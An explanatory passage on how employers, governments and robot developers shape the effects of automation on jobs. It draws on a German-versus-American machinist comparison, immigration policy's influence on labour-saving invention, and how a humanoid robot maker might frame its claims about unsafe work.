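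Employers can design very different jobs around similar machines. Riek and Irani cite the journalist Simon Head, who compared a workshop in Chemnitz, Germany, with the American manufacturers Caterpillar and John Deere. In Chemnitz, managers sent skilled machinists a specification and let them decide how to make the part with advanced machine tools. At the American companies, engineers specified the process in detail and the machinists carried it out. The German workers had strong unions, which a machine tool supplier could not have given them.

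States even influence which machines companies invent. Partnership on AI argues that rich countries with ageing populations create an artificial shortage of workers by restricting immigration, which makes labour-saving machines more profitable to develop. Companies then sell these machines around the world, including in countries that badly need jobs. A robot maker can't change migration rules, but it can consider that a machine designed for a warehouse with unfilled jobs may displace workers when it is sold in a city where jobs are scarce.

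A developer alone decides what it claims in public. Figure could say that its robots now do repetitive work in a car plant, name the injuries this work causes, and publish how many fewer occur. It could still present its promise about unsafe jobs as a future goal and say which jobs it means.
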